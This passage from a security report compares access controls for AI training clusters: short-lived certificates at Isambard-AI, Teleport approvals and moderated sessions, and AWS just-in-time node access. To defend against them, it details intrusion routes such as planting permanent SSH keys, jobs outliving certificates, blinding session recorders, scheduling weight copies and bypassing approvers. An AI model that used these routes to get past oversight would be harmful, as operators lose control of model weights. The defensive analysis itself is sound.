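Administrators at Isambard-AI use separate accounts and a separate access route. Alam and colleagues planned for about 20 administrators, all employed at the centre. At least one other person confirms each new administrator's identity. Administrators sign in through the cloud provider's login service, with a hardware key as the second factor, and receive a role for a limited time. That role gives access to a private network, built with Tailscale, which leads to a bastion used only for management. Each service then checks the administrator's permissions again, and no role covers every service.

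The April 2024 slides *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024) listed SSH certificates for administrators only as a possibility. The limits on administrators therefore come mainly from the roles and the private network. The design paper does not specify how long a role lasts. It describes a human check when an administrator's account is created, but does not describe a second person approving each use of the account.

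The separation protects the more powerful accounts if someone steals a user's certificate, and perhaps even if they steal the key that signs users' certificates. It does not stop someone who logs in as a user and exploits a flaw to become root on a login node, as the 2020 intruders did elsewhere, because that attack doesn't use the administrators' route.

### From the login node to the training nodes

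The certificate gets a user only as far as the login node. Many Slurm clusters control access beyond it with pam_slurm_adopt, which refuses an SSH login to a node where the user has no running job. Alam and colleagues do not say whether Isambard-AI uses pam_slurm_adopt.

The module acts after the node has checked the user's key or certificate. It places the session in the same group of processes as the user's job, with the same limits on memory and GPUs, so that Slurm can stop both together. If the user has several jobs on the node, the module tries to identify the one the connection came from. If it can't, it picks the newest by default.

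This works well as a just-in-time grant for a two-hour job. But the owner of a three-week training run is allowed onto all of its nodes for the full three weeks, 42 times as long as an Isambard-AI certificate lasts, and those nodes hold the model in memory. The rule keeps out users who have no part in the run, but it doesn't stop an intruder who steals the owner's credentials on day 15.

The owner may still need a fresh certificate every day to reach the login node, but whether the certificate's time limit also applies to the connection from there to the training nodes depends on which credentials those nodes accept. If they read authorized_keys from a shared home directory, an intruder can add a permanent key there during a single session. Anyone who can run a program on the login node under any account could then use that key to reach the training nodes until the job ends.

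A user can also create this permission by submitting a job. An intruder with a valid certificate can do the same, and can run code on the training node without opening a shell there, because Slurm runs the job's script under the user's account. BriCS tells users to submit long-running work to Slurm instead of leaving it on a login node, and such a job can start or continue after the certificate has expired. If the training nodes can connect to the internet, the script could copy files out or give the intruder a new way in. Staff who respond to a stolen certificate should therefore check the user's queued and running jobs as well as open sessions.

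### Tests and usage

Alam and colleagues built the system in less than six months. At a conference in September 2024, 45 trainees logged in and ran notebooks on the machine at the same time. They used Jupyter, a web tool for running code, which starts a session on a training node without SSH. The same identity broker controls that route and issues a time-limited token for it, so users cannot avoid the sign-in by using the browser. The test showed that the web route could handle that many users at once, but it did not cover the SSH certificates or attempts to break in.

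In April 2024, Williams and Alam listed penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, as work in progress, but the later paper reports no results from it. An independent assessment against the British government's Cyber Assessment Framework was also still to come. The paper gives no figures for certificates issued, refused or stolen, so the case for 12-hour certificates at Isambard-AI depends on the design and on what happened at centres with permanent keys.

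The paper describes other shortcomings. The division into separate networks can be confusing and may be hard to extend as the service grows. Encryption is not yet common in the fast internal networks and shared file systems of supercomputers. Where files are unencrypted, someone who gets past the login and the file permissions can read a checkpoint without a decryption key.

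## Teleport: a broker that issues certificates and collects approvals

Teleport, an access broker from a company of the same name, combines all four controls in one product. It issues short-lived certificates, relays users' connections, grants extra permissions on request, and can require several people to approve a request. At Isambard-AI, by contrast, separate programs sign the certificates and relay the connections.

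Only the paid Enterprise edition includes the full approval system and moderated sessions, in which a second person watches. According to Teleport's *Just-in-Time Access Requests*, Community Edition users can request a role only from the command line, and an administrator has to approve the request with a command on the central server.

### How the broker connects an engineer to a node

Teleport's architecture guide describes three main parts. One of them, the Auth Service, is the CA. It also stores the permissions administrators have defined and collects the audit log and session recordings.

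According to Teleport, the Proxy Service relays connections without decrypting them and is typically the only part of the system that people can reach from the public internet.

For SSH, an agent is a program that runs on the node itself. It opens an outbound connection to the proxy and receives users' traffic over that connection, so the node doesn't have to accept connections from outside. Operators can also keep an ordinary OpenSSH server on the node and configure it to trust Teleport's CA.

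The CA writes the user's roles into each certificate. A role is a named set of permissions, such as logging in as root on every server with the label "training". When an engineer connects, the agent checks the CA's signature and allows the login only if the roles permit it.

Labels therefore matter as much as roles. Teleport's *Restrict Access for Privileged Accounts* warns that people who can change labels can also change who gets access. For example, someone with root on a training node might relabel it as a development server, which would open it to every engineer with access to development servers. The new label would remain after that person's root access expired.

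Teleport controls only the access routes that pass through it. It handles Kubernetes commands as well as SSH, which is useful on clusters like CoreWeave's, where a Kubernetes command can open a root shell. But Slurm's command for opening a shell on a training node doesn't go through Teleport's agent, so the operator has to restrict it separately.

### One request for root on a training node

Suppose an AI company defines a role called training-root, which gives access to the root account on its training nodes. Nobody holds the role permanently, but engineers may request it. The table lists the company's settings next to the defaults in Teleport's *Configure Access Requests*.

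| Setting | In this example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the request | Required | Optional |
| Approvals needed | Two | One |
| Refusals that block the request | One | One |
| Time for reviewers to answer | One hour | One hour |
| Lifetime of each certificate | One hour | At most the time left in the user's current login |
| Total length of the grant | Four hours | Same as the certificate |

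A request then goes through seven steps.

1. The engineer signs in to Teleport in the morning and receives a certificate with ordinary roles only.
2. In the afternoon a training run hangs, and the engineer tries to open a root shell on one of its nodes. Teleport refuses. The engineer's Teleport program then offers to request training-root and asks for a reason.
3. Teleport notifies the reviewers through Slack, email or another tool that the company has connected.
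4. Two colleagues read the reason and approve. The engineer can't be one of the two.
5. The CA issues a new certificate, which adds training-root to the engineer's ordinary roles.
6. The agent checks the certificate, opens the root shell and records the session. The recording goes to the Auth Service.
7. The certificate expires after an hour. The engineer can collect another without asking the reviewers again, until the four-hour grant ends.

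Because of the last step, the exposure window can be much longer than the certificate's lifetime. Teleport allows grants of up to 14 days. If the company had chosen that limit, an intruder on the engineer's laptop could have collected 336 one-hour certificates in a row after a single approval.

The example role also opens every training node, though the engineer needs only one. Teleport 19, released on 23 November 2026, added the option to request a particular account on a particular node. This limits what a thief can reach directly with the certificate, but Guo and colleagues warned that on some clusters, root on one compute node may amount to root on all of them.

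Some roles are too dangerous to grant even for an hour. Teleport's *Role Access Requests* warns reviewers that someone given a role that can edit other roles could permanently upgrade their own access.

### What the approvers have to go on

Approval protects the nodes only if reviewers can tell a genuine request from a false one. In the guide's demonstration, an engineer gives "please" as the reason and the reviewer answers "okay". A reviewer who sees ten such requests a day would probably approve an intruder's too.

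GitLab, which makes a software development platform, expects more of its reviewers. Its *Teleport Approver Workflow*, a checklist for its production systems, requires the reason for a request to contain a permanent link, usually to an issue in the company's tracker. The issue must explain why the engineer needs access now. An intruder could still link to a genuine issue, but would have to find one that fits the request.

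Teleport's *Reducing the Blast Radius of Attacks* suggests that reviewers contact the requester before approving. This is a good defense against someone who has taken over the requester's account, provided that the reviewer phones or walks over, because a message to the laptop used for the request might reach the intruder instead.

Companies can set several approval rules for one role, and a request needs to satisfy only one of them. One of Teleport's examples normally requires three approvals, but only one if the requester's reason begins with "Ticket" and a number and the reviewer also writes a reason. The rule checks only the wording, not whether the ticket exists. An intruder who knew this could type "Ticket 1" and would have to deceive one reviewer instead of three.

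If a company connects Teleport to an on-call system such as PagerDuty, Teleport can also automatically approve any request from an engineer who is on call for a service the company has listed. This makes sense at night, when a failed run wastes money every minute and nobody else is awake. But it also means that an intruder who controls the on-call engineer's laptop can get access without a second person's approval. A company could reserve automatic approval for a less powerful role and require human approval for root.

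Attackers can also target the reviewers' accounts. Teleport suggests a design with no special reviewer role, in which any two ordinary users can approve a third user's request and the resulting certificate lasts at most four hours. To get a certificate without deceiving anyone, an attacker would need three accounts, one to make the request and two to approve it. That is an obstacle if the accounts belong to separate people with separate computers, but less of one if the same malicious software update can reach all three computers.

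### A second factor for every session

By default, a user who signs in to Teleport in the morning can open sessions all day without another check. Teleport's *Per-session MFA* describes an option that requires multi-factor authentication (MFA) each time the user opens a session, typically by touching a small hardware key. A thief who has copied the certificate and private key from the laptop's disk then can't use them to start a session.

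One-time codes, which Karlsruhe introduced after the 2020 attacks, do not satisfy this check. An attacker can trick a user into typing a code into a fake web page. The hardware keys Teleport requires prevent this because each works only with the site where the user registered it.

Before version 19, Teleport issued a separate certificate for each SSH session after the user touched the key. Version 19 makes the check part of opening the session and ties it to that session. Teleport says this reduces the risk of someone bypassing the second factor.

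The protection is weaker for Kubernetes, which many AI companies use to run their clusters. Engineers who don't want to touch a security key for every command can start a helper program on their laptop that holds the permission for them. From version 18.12, one touch can cover every Kubernetes cluster the engineer selects, and Teleport's guide uses 500 clusters as an example. The helper can keep working until its certificates expire, so an intruder on the laptop could send commands through it during that time. Operators can set a shorter limit.

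With SSH too, an intruder on the laptop can still type into a session the engineer has opened, because the hardware key confirms only that the engineer wanted to connect.

### Sessions that need a moderator

For the most sensitive nodes, a company can require a second person to be present throughout the session. Teleport's *Joining Sessions* explains how this works. After the engineer connects, the session doesn't start until a moderator joins. The moderator sees the terminal and can end the session at any time. If the moderator leaves, Teleport ends the session, unless the company has set it to pause until a moderator returns.

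When the per-session second factor is on, Teleport also checks that the moderator is still present. It prompts the moderator to use the hardware key every 30 seconds and disconnects them after 60 seconds without a response. This is impractical for an eight-hour debugging session but could be reasonable for ten minutes of work on a node that holds the weights of an unreleased model.

A moderator protects better than an approver against an insider acting in bad faith, because the moderator sees what happens after the approval. But the moderator has to understand what they see, and a command that edits one number in a training configuration may look like an ordinary fix. The engineer can also run it before the moderator can react. Copying a large model takes longer, so a moderator has a better chance of stopping exfiltration than tampering, if the copying is visible on the screen.

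Teleport also prompts participants in a moderated session to approve file transfers, and it supports these transfers only through its web interface. A user can still send a file by typing an ordinary network command into the shell. Teleport does not restrict the network, so the operator has to block unwanted outgoing connections from the nodes by other means.

A configuration mistake can remove the moderator without anyone noticing. Large companies sometimes link several Teleport installations so that users of a central one can reach servers in the others. A rule in the central installation that requires a moderator applies only to that installation's own servers. If the training nodes belong to another installation, the company has to set the same rule there.

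### Closing sessions and cutting off users

Operators can turn on a setting called disconnect_expired_cert, which, according to Teleport, disconnects SSH sessions whose certificates have expired. In the training-root example, the company would need this setting for the one-hour limit to apply to the root shell as well as to new logins. A separate setting closes idle sessions. According to Teleport's help page on timeouts, an idle session stays open unless one of these settings or a similar rule closes it.

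Staff sometimes need to end access before a certificate expires. Teleport issues too many certificates every day to use lists of revoked ones. Teleport's *Revoking Access* gives two alternatives. Staff can replace the CA's key, which invalidates every user's certificate and requires copying the new public key to any OpenSSH servers. Or they can create a lock, which is much less disruptive.

A Teleport lock closes every session that matches a chosen target and refuses new ones. *Session and Identity Locking* lists the possible targets, including a user, a role, a laptop the company has registered, a hardware key, a server and a single access request. If a reviewer approves a request by mistake, for example, staff can lock that request without affecting the engineer's ordinary access. They could also lock the account name root, which would stop everyone from logging in as root through Teleport.

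Locks are a clear improvement on OpenSSH's revocation lists, which servers check only at login. With both, however, somebody has to discover the intrusion first.

Locks also depend on contact between the node and the Auth Service. If a node loses contact, it keeps using the last locks it received, unless the company has chosen strict mode. Strict mode ends all sessions when the node can't confirm that its locks are up to date. This is safer, but an outage of the Auth Service would then cut off every engineer, perhaps while a training run was failing. Teleport allows the mode to be set for each role, so a company could use strict mode only for training-root.

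A lock doesn't undo what the user has already done on the node, and an intruder who became root may have tampered with the agent. After locking a user who had root, staff should also disconnect the node from the network and rebuild it.

### What session recordings can miss

Teleport's ordinary recording stores what appears on the terminal. It usually leaves out passwords, because terminals do not display them. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* lists three ways in which it can also miss commands:

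- The user can encode a command so that its meaning is not visible on the screen.
- The user can upload a script and run it. The recording contains the script's output but not the commands inside it.
- The user can turn off the display of typed text.

Enhanced recording addresses all three. It uses BPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to log the programs that start and the network connections they make. If someone runs a disguised command to upload a file, the log should show the real program and the address it contacted.

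Operators have to turn on enhanced recording for each node. By default, it logs commands and network connections but not disk activity. A company that wants to know who opened a checkpoint should also record disk events, although a busy training node may produce a great many of them.

More seriously, a person with root can interfere with the recorder. According to Teleport's guide, they can disable the libraries the recorder needs, change how Teleport runs or tamper with the kernel. The recording may also miss commands that run through a background service, such as the system's scheduler. During the session, an intruder could schedule a copy of the weights for the following night, and the recording might show only the scheduling.

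Recording therefore protects best against people without root, while the engineer in the example has asked for root. It is still useful because someone who disables the recorder can't alter, from the node, events that have already reached the Auth Service, unlike the logs that the 2020 intruders edited. A recording that suddenly stops is also suspicious, but only helps if someone is monitoring for it.

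Version 19 makes the audit log more reliable after a crash or network failure. Its agents store undelivered events on the node's disk until the Auth Service has received them, whereas version 18 agents kept them in memory and dropped some when delivery fell behind. However, someone with root may be able to delete stored events before they are delivered. The stored events can also contain sensitive data, and Teleport encrypts them only if the operator has turned on encryption for session recordings.

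### The 2025 authentication bypass

In June 2025, Teleport announced that its engineers had found a critical flaw, CVE-2025-49825, that could let a remote attacker bypass authentication. According to Arghire's *Critical Authentication Bypass Flaw Patched in Teleport*, the attacker could get past SSH authentication and reach the systems Teleport managed.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-49825* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 for the flaw because the attack works over a network, is simple, and requires no account or user action. The flaw affected nearly every version up to 17.5.1. Teleport fixed it in six release series at once, from version 12 (in 12.4.35) to version 17 (in 17.5.2).

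The controls in the training-root example would not have reliably kept out an attacker who could exploit this flaw. Short-lived certificates, written reasons and two approvers all depend on the software correctly checking who is connecting, and an attacker who bypasses that check does not need to submit a request.

To fix the flaw completely, operators had to update both the proxy and the agents. Teleport's *Critical security patch available, please update immediately* (2025) says that the company's hosted service was not affected. Teleport also let organizations above the Community Edition's limits on staff or revenue use the fixed versions if they installed them within 30 days. The company withheld the technical details until 30 June to give users time to update.

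For a training cluster with 1,000 nodes, this meant updating up to 1,000 agents as well as the proxy. An agent is a separate program, so updating it should be easier than the system updates for which Bath had to clear its cluster of jobs. But a node that is switched off or fails to update may remain vulnerable. Central control helped because Teleport could lock agents automatically, and according to Arghire it did so for some agents running vulnerable versions. Locking made those nodes safer, but engineers could not reach them through Teleport until someone updated the agents.

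Arghire also quoted the security company Fortinet, which as of June 2025 knew of no public exploit for the flaw and no attacks using it. An account of how to exploit the flaw has appeared since, so any installation that still runs an old version is at greater risk.

Before version 19, Teleport let a Kubernetes role with permission to read certain objects also send requests through the Kubernetes server to programs on the cluster's nodes. Version 19 requires a separate permission for this. Teleport's release notes describe this as a change in behavior rather than a fix for a security flaw, but operators of older versions should check which "read-only" roles have this access.

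### The BeyondTrust key and the US Treasury

In December 2024, attackers reached computers at the US Treasury through a hosted service from BeyondTrust, a company that sells remote-access software. The Treasury used the service to give its staff technical support. Such a service lets a technician see and control an employee's computer remotely, so it brokers access to desktop computers much as Teleport brokers access to servers.

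The attackers had stolen an API key belonging to the infrastructure of BeyondTrust's Remote Support service. An API key is a secret that one program uses to identify itself to another. According to WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, the attackers used the key to reset the passwords of local accounts in customers' copies of the service. Local accounts exist inside the product, separate from the customer's staff accounts. The incident involved 17 customers.

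SiliconANGLE (2024), citing the Treasury's letter to Congress, reported that the attackers used the service to reach the department's workstations and some unclassified documents. Bloomberg later put the number of computers at 400, according to CyberArk's *The US Treasury Attack*. The material included sensitive law-enforcement information and files on investigations by the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. CyberArk competes with BeyondTrust, but the figure comes from Bloomberg's reporting.

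The security company Wiz attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By its account, BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity on 2 December and identified the stolen key within three days. On 5 December it revoked the key and suspended the affected copies of the service. The Treasury learned of the breach on 8 December, six days after the first warning sign. We can't tell from these dates how long the theft went unnoticed, because they don't show when the attackers first used the key.

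When the news site The Stack reported on the breach, BeyondTrust had not explained how the key was exposed. During its investigation, the company found two flaws in its software, one of which scored 9.8 for severity and let a remote attacker run commands without logging in. On 13 January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the second flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CyberArk's researchers inferred that the more severe flaw might help explain how the attackers obtained the key.

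Even excellent rules for approving its own technicians' access might not have protected the Treasury, because the stolen key belonged to the vendor. If a similar key at the vendor of a training cluster's broker let its holder create accounts or change roles, the holder could bypass the two approvers in the training-root example. Buyers should therefore ask which of the vendor's employees and programs can change a customer's accounts, and whether those changes appear in a log that the customer controls.

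Customers can also reduce the number of local accounts in a broker. They usually keep a few for emergencies, when their normal sign-in system is down. The BeyondTrust attackers used local accounts, so customers that keep them should ensure that resetting a password is not enough to log in, for example by also requiring a hardware key.

### One place to defend, and one place to attack

A broker gives staff one place to see who has access, keep records and cut someone off. After the 2020 attacks, Edinburgh had to make every ARCHER user replace a key and a password. With Teleport, its staff could have locked suspicious accounts in minutes and required everyone else to sign in again. Logs outside the cluster would also have made it harder for the intruders to hide. A broker also makes patching simpler, but the agents on the nodes may still need updates, as they did for CVE-2025-49825.

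The objection to a broker is that an attacker who compromises it can open every node at once. Like a thief with Isambard-AI's signing key, someone who controls Teleport's Auth Service can sign certificates for anyone. Whoever controls the Auth Service can also change the approval rules and may be able to alter the records that would show what they did.

Permanent keys don't avoid the problem entirely, because nodes that use them usually run the same SSH software and share any serious flaw in it. The 2020 intruders also spread from one centre to the next without needing a central system. For most companies with many engineers and many nodes, a well-run broker is probably safer than thousands of uncounted permanent keys.

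For a company with valuable model weights, the choice is harder, because a skilled attacker has good reason to spend months on the broker alone. The company can limit the damage, though each measure gives staff more to maintain. It can run a separate Teleport installation for the training nodes, so that a mistake in the office installation doesn't expose them. It can make the proxy reachable only through a private network, as Isambard-AI does for its administrators' route. It can also copy the audit log to storage that the broker's administrators can't change, and block most outgoing traffic from the nodes, which would slow exfiltration even if the broker failed completely.

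The company also has to decide who runs the Auth Service. In the hosted version, Teleport runs it together with the proxy, and in June 2025 customers of that version did not have to patch either one. But they depend on Teleport's security, as the Treasury depended on BeyondTrust's. A company that runs its own Auth Service keeps control of the signing keys but has to install urgent patches itself. For access to frontier model weights, self-hosting seems better if the company has staff who can update the proxy and every agent within a day or so. Otherwise, the hosted service may be safer.

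## AWS Session Manager and just-in-time node access on rented GPU clusters

A cloud company that rents out GPU servers can also broker access to them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this with Session Manager, which opens a command line on a server without an SSH key or an open inbound port. Session Manager is part of Systems Manager, a set of tools for administering servers. In April 2025, AWS added just-in-time node access, which lets a company require engineers to request access and get colleagues' approval each time (AWS, 2025).

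A customer who rents servers from AWS already depends on AWS's security, so Session Manager doesn't add another vendor the way BeyondTrust's broker did at the Treasury. The customer's own AWS account becomes the main target, because its permissions determine who gets a shell.

### How a session reaches the node

AWS manages permissions for people and programs through IAM (Identity and Access Management). An engineer usually signs in through their company's login system and takes on an IAM role, a set of permissions that comes with temporary credentials. A Session Manager login then takes five steps.

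1. The SSM Agent, a program on the node, connects outward to AWS over the port that encrypted web traffic uses, and waits.
2. The engineer asks AWS for a session on a particular node.
3. AWS checks that the engineer's role includes a permission named ssm:StartSession, which can cover all nodes or only some.
4. AWS returns a token and a web address that, in AWS's description, leads back to the agent.
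5. The engineer's laptop connects to that address. AWS relays the commands to the agent and the output to the laptop.

A node running the Session Manager agent can refuse every incoming connection, as it can with Teleport's agent. AWS says this closes a common entry point for attackers. The agent can also reach AWS over a private link, so the node doesn't need internet access.

However, data can leave the node through the Session Manager agent's connection. AWS Labs' guide *SSH Into Your HyperPod Cluster* includes a command for copying files from a node to a laptop this way. A company that blocks all other outgoing traffic to protect its model weights still has to control who can use this route.

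### Root on HyperPod nodes

SageMaker HyperPod is Amazon's service for large training clusters. Customers run it with Slurm or Kubernetes, and engineers can reach the nodes through Session Manager with either. They identify a node by its cluster, group and server number. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports node actions from the console* (2026) describes a shortcut added in February that lets operators pick any node on a web page and open a session there.

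At Isambard-AI, users first connect to a login node. A Session Manager user can connect directly to a training node. The session doesn't pass through the node's SSH server, so the Slurm module that refuses SSH logins to nodes where the user has no job wouldn't normally block it.

AWS's *Accessing your SageMaker HyperPod cluster nodes* shows a new session opening as root, while AWS's *Mapping cluster users to IAM principals for access* gives the default user as ssm-user, a shared account. An operator can check a given cluster's default by opening a session and running `whoami`. Neither default suits a cluster with many users, because the node's own logs may not show which person ran a command.

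Operators can use Session Manager's Run As setting to open each session under the person's own Linux account. AWS reads the account's name from a tag on the person's IAM role or user. Anyone who can edit that tag can change which account the person gets.

Permissions to start sessions are often broad too. AWS's sample policy for scientists on HyperPod lets them start and end sessions on all resources. This is standing access, even though the role's credentials expire. A narrower sample in the AWS Labs guide covers one named cluster and lets users end only their own sessions, but it still gives them standing access to every node in that cluster.

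AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor can now use this route too. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now offers troubleshooting skills for AI coding assistants* (2026) announced instructions that let them collect evidence from the nodes through Systems Manager. According to AWS Labs' *HyperPod SSM Access*, the commands run as root by default, and AWS allows three new sessions per second for each account. At that rate, an assistant, or an intruder who had taken over the engineer's laptop, could run a command on each of 1,000 nodes in under six minutes. The limit protects AWS's service from overload but is too high to give defenders much time.

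### Requests, approvals and denials

Under just-in-time node access, an engineer who tries to connect has to enter a reason. AWS then looks for a policy that applies to the node. AWS's *Create approval policies for your nodes* describes three types:

- An auto-approval policy lets certain users connect to certain nodes without a reviewer. The access window is always one hour.
- A manual approval policy sends the request to reviewers. The company sets the access window, from 1 to 336 hours (two weeks), and can require several levels of approval, each of which has to finish before the next begins.
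- A deny-access policy prevents automatic approval. It applies to every account in the company's AWS organization.

A person covered by a deny-access policy can still send a request to human reviewers, so the policy's name is misleading. AWS evaluates the deny-access policy first, then the auto-approval policy, then the manual ones.

AWS's *Create manual approval policies for just-in-time node access* gives a maximum of five approval levels with up to five approvers each, and an approver can be a whole group. More levels make it less likely that deceiving one reviewer will let an intruder in, but each level adds to the wait for access while a training run is down.

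If no policy applies to a node, nobody can request access to it. Requests also fail if two manual policies match the node through different tags, so someone who adds a tag for the accounting department could accidentally lock out the engineers.

Once the reviewers approve, the engineer can start as many sessions on the node as needed until the window closes. The approval covers only the node named in the request, so it is narrower than the training-root role in the Teleport example, which gave access to every training node.

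Automatic approval is much weaker than manual approval. AWS's launch article suggests it for on-call engineers, but this has the same drawback as Teleport's link to PagerDuty. An intruder on a covered engineer's laptop can also make a new request every hour. For the people it covers, automatic approval is close to standing access, except that each request leaves a record that AWS keeps for a year, including the stated reason.

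### Price and coverage

As of August 2026, just-in-time node access was a paid feature with a free trial, and it worked only when the requester and the node were in the same AWS account and region, according to AWS's *Just-in-time node access frequently asked questions*. A company with clusters in several regions has to maintain separate approval policies for each region.

The newsletter Last Week in AWS reported in May 2025 that prices for just-in-time node access started at $10 per node per month, which it called "frankly absurd". At that price, using the service on a 1,000-node cluster would cost $10,000 a month. That is a lot for a fleet of small web servers but very little compared with the rent for 1,000 GPU servers.

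It is less clear whether the feature covers HyperPod. AWS's *Statement structure and built-in operators for auto-approval and deny-access policies* lists two kinds of node, EC2 instances (AWS's ordinary rented servers) and "managed instances" (other machines that run the agent), and doesn't mention HyperPod. The AWS Labs guide treats HyperPod nodes as managed instances when it sets permissions, which suggests that just-in-time access might work on them. But HyperPod nodes have their own address format, and at least one other Systems Manager function, which sends a command without opening a session, doesn't accept it. A HyperPod customer should try a request on one node before planning around the feature.

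### An example policy for a training cluster

Suppose an AI company trains its models on EC2 instances in one account and one region. It gives each instance a tag named Access and sets the following rules.

| Servers | Access tag | Who approves | Access window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development servers, with no route to the checkpoints | dev | Nobody, for members of the engineering group | 1 hour (fixed) |
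| Login nodes | login | One team lead | 8 hours |
| Training nodes | training | One training lead, then one member of the security team | 2 hours |

Sessions on the login nodes need a reviewer's approval because these nodes share storage with the training nodes, so a root session there may be enough to read the checkpoints. A company that has set up Run As and tested its file permissions might reasonably approve login-node sessions automatically.

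All three rules use the same tag name, and a server can have only one value for it, so no server can match two of the manual policies and cause a conflict.

The company also adds a deny-access policy, written in AWS's policy language, Cedar:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AWS::SSM::Action::"getTokenForInstanceAccess",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.hasTag("Access") &&
  (resource.getTag("Access") == "login" ||
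   resource.getTag("Access") == "training")
};
```

The policy applies to everyone and to every server with one of the two tags, because it doesn't name a user ("principal") or a node ("resource"). If an administrator later wrote an auto-approval policy for on-call engineers and forgot to exclude the training nodes, the central deny-access policy would override it, and requests for those nodes would go to the two reviewers.

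When a training run hangs, an engineer requests access to one of its nodes and describes the problem. The request goes to the security team only after the training lead approves it. If the security team approves it at 14:00, the engineer can start sessions on that node until 16:00.

### After the access window closes

AWS does not end an open session when the access window closes. The automatic expiry described in the launch article applies only to the permission to start sessions. AWS's *Just-in-time node access using Systems Manager* recommends that companies also set a maximum session duration and an idle timeout.

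By default, Session Manager closes a session after 20 minutes without user activity, and operators can set this idle timeout from 1 to 60 minutes, according to AWS's *Specify an idle session timeout value*. Users who keep typing can avoid the idle timeout but not the maximum session duration, which operators have to turn on. AWS (2021) introduced the maximum duration mainly to save resources used by unattended sessions.

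Suppose, in the example, the company sets the maximum session length at one hour. An engineer who connects at 15:59 can stay until 16:59, so a two-hour grant can give almost three hours of access. The longest possible access is the window plus the maximum session length. A short maximum is only a small nuisance, since the engineer can reconnect without a new approval while the window is open.

The company can't easily give its training nodes a stricter limit than its development servers, because session preferences apply to a whole account and region. Putting the training nodes in a separate account would solve this. It would also make a mistake in the development account's permissions less likely to expose them.

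AWS's *End a session* warns that programs on the node keep running when a session times out or the user closes the window. If the user closes the window, the session also stays on the list of active sessions for 30 days, so the list doesn't reliably show who is connected. Staff who suspect an intrusion can cut off a session immediately with the Terminate button, but they should then check the node for programs that are still running.

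Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure also offer temporary access to servers, and a company that rents servers from either should check whether a session stays open after its access grant expires.

### What the logs contain

AWS advertises session recording as part of just-in-time access, but the video-like recordings cover only remote-desktop sessions on Windows servers. Training nodes generally run Linux, for which AWS's *Update just-in-time node access session preferences* recommends streaming a log of each session to CloudWatch, AWS's logging service. The log contains the commands, the times and the user's identity, so it can show who was typing even if everyone shares the root account. As with Teleport's recordings, someone with root can still hide what a command does.

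Ordinary Session Manager has a larger logging gap. Engineers often want to use SSH inside a Session Manager connection because their code editors and file-copying tools depend on it. AWS relays the encrypted SSH traffic but can't read it, and states that logging isn't available for these sessions or for port forwarding. The company may know that an engineer was connected for an hour, but not whether they read a log file or copied a checkpoint.

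The AWS Labs guide lists audit logging among the benefits of Session Manager and then explains how to set up SSH through it, but does not mention that the log will be empty for SSH sessions. It also tells users to add their public key to authorized_keys on the node, and its command for creating the key sets no passphrase. The result is the same kind of key that the 2020 intruders used. The firewall blocks direct use of the key from the internet, but someone already inside the cluster might use it to move to that node. The key also remains in authorized_keys after the user's cloud permission ends.

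Just-in-time access closes much of this gap. The policy AWS attaches to each approved session permits the standard shell and allows port forwarding only for remote desktop, so an engineer can't use an approved grant to open an unlogged SSH tunnel. The AI assistants' scripts would probably fail too, since they use a different type of session. A company that relies on those scripts might be tempted to keep the old permission for the assistants, which would undo much of the benefit.

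### Sessions that skip the approval

Turning on just-in-time access doesn't remove anyone's existing permissions. AWS's *Start a just-in-time node access session* explains that people who still have ssm:StartSession continue to use ordinary Session Manager. They don't see a request form, and reviewers aren't notified of the session. A company could write the example policy above, test it on new employees, and not notice that its longest-serving engineers bypass it because they still have the old permission.

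An immediate switch to just-in-time node access could lock everyone out, so AWS's *Moving to just-in-time node access from Session Manager* advises companies to run both systems side by side, start with a small group, and then remove the old Session Manager permission from one group at a time. The security benefit comes only when the old permission is removed, and the company has to search every role for it, including roles that belong to programs.

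A ban on ssm:StartSession would need an exception for the temporary tokens that AWS issues after an approval, because those tokens carry the same permission.

Removing ssm:StartSession also leaves other ways to reach a node. On ordinary EC2 instances, a role with the ssm:SendCommand permission can run a command on a node without opening a session. The AWS Labs guide suggests this permission for clusters with several users. An auditor who checks only who can open a shell would miss roles that have it.

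Some administrators can change the access rules. AWS's sample policy for creating HyperPod clusters lets its holder add permissions to any role in the account and change the tags on roles and servers. In the example, that person could restore ssm:StartSession to an ordinary role or, as with Teleport's labels, open a training node to every engineer by changing its tag to "dev". AWS intends the policy for people who build clusters, who need wide powers for a short time. If a company leaves it attached to an everyday role, anyone using that role can bypass both reviewers.

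Anyone with the right permission can also edit the approval policies. AWS's *Setting up just-in-time access with Systems Manager* explains how to restrict who can change them. Its sample role for configuring the feature can edit both the approval policies and the session preferences, so whoever holds it could weaken the approvals and turn off logging. The company should reserve that role for a few people who do not work on the training nodes, and alert the security team whenever anyone uses it.

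The company also can't limit access requests to its private network or to people who have used a second factor. IAM supports these conditions for many calls, but not for the ones that request access and collect the token. The company has to make these checks earlier, when the engineer signs in. An intruder who steals the role's temporary credentials after that point can submit requests from elsewhere until the credentials expire. The two reviewers would still have to approve requests for the training nodes, but nobody would review requests for the development servers.

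An intruder who controls a role with ssm:StartSession or ssm:SendCommand does not need to install a remote-control program, because the SSM Agent already provides remote control. The agent runs on every node, can execute commands as root, and connects to an AWS address that the firewall has to allow. In network traffic, an intruder's session would look much like an engineer's. Defenders would have to find it in the cloud account's records, for example by looking for training-node sessions without a matching access request.

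## Google: temporary roles, approved commands and a second person

When a reviewer approves a just-in-time session on AWS, the engineer can run any command on the node until the session ends. Google is stricter on its production machines, the computers that run its services. Most staff can't open a shell there, so they send a command to a proxy, which runs it for them. A colleague often has to approve the command first.

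The most recent full description is Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, updated in June 2026. Its examples of services with the strictest controls are databases, file storage and Borg, the program that schedules work on Google's machines. None of these is an AI training cluster, so it is unclear how far the same rules apply to training.

### Temporary membership of a role

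Programs on Borg run under production roles, which are identities with their own data and permissions. Members of a role can read, change or delete its data and run code with its authority. The engineers who maintain a service need these powers occasionally. If they are permanent members, an intruder who takes over any of their accounts gains the same powers.

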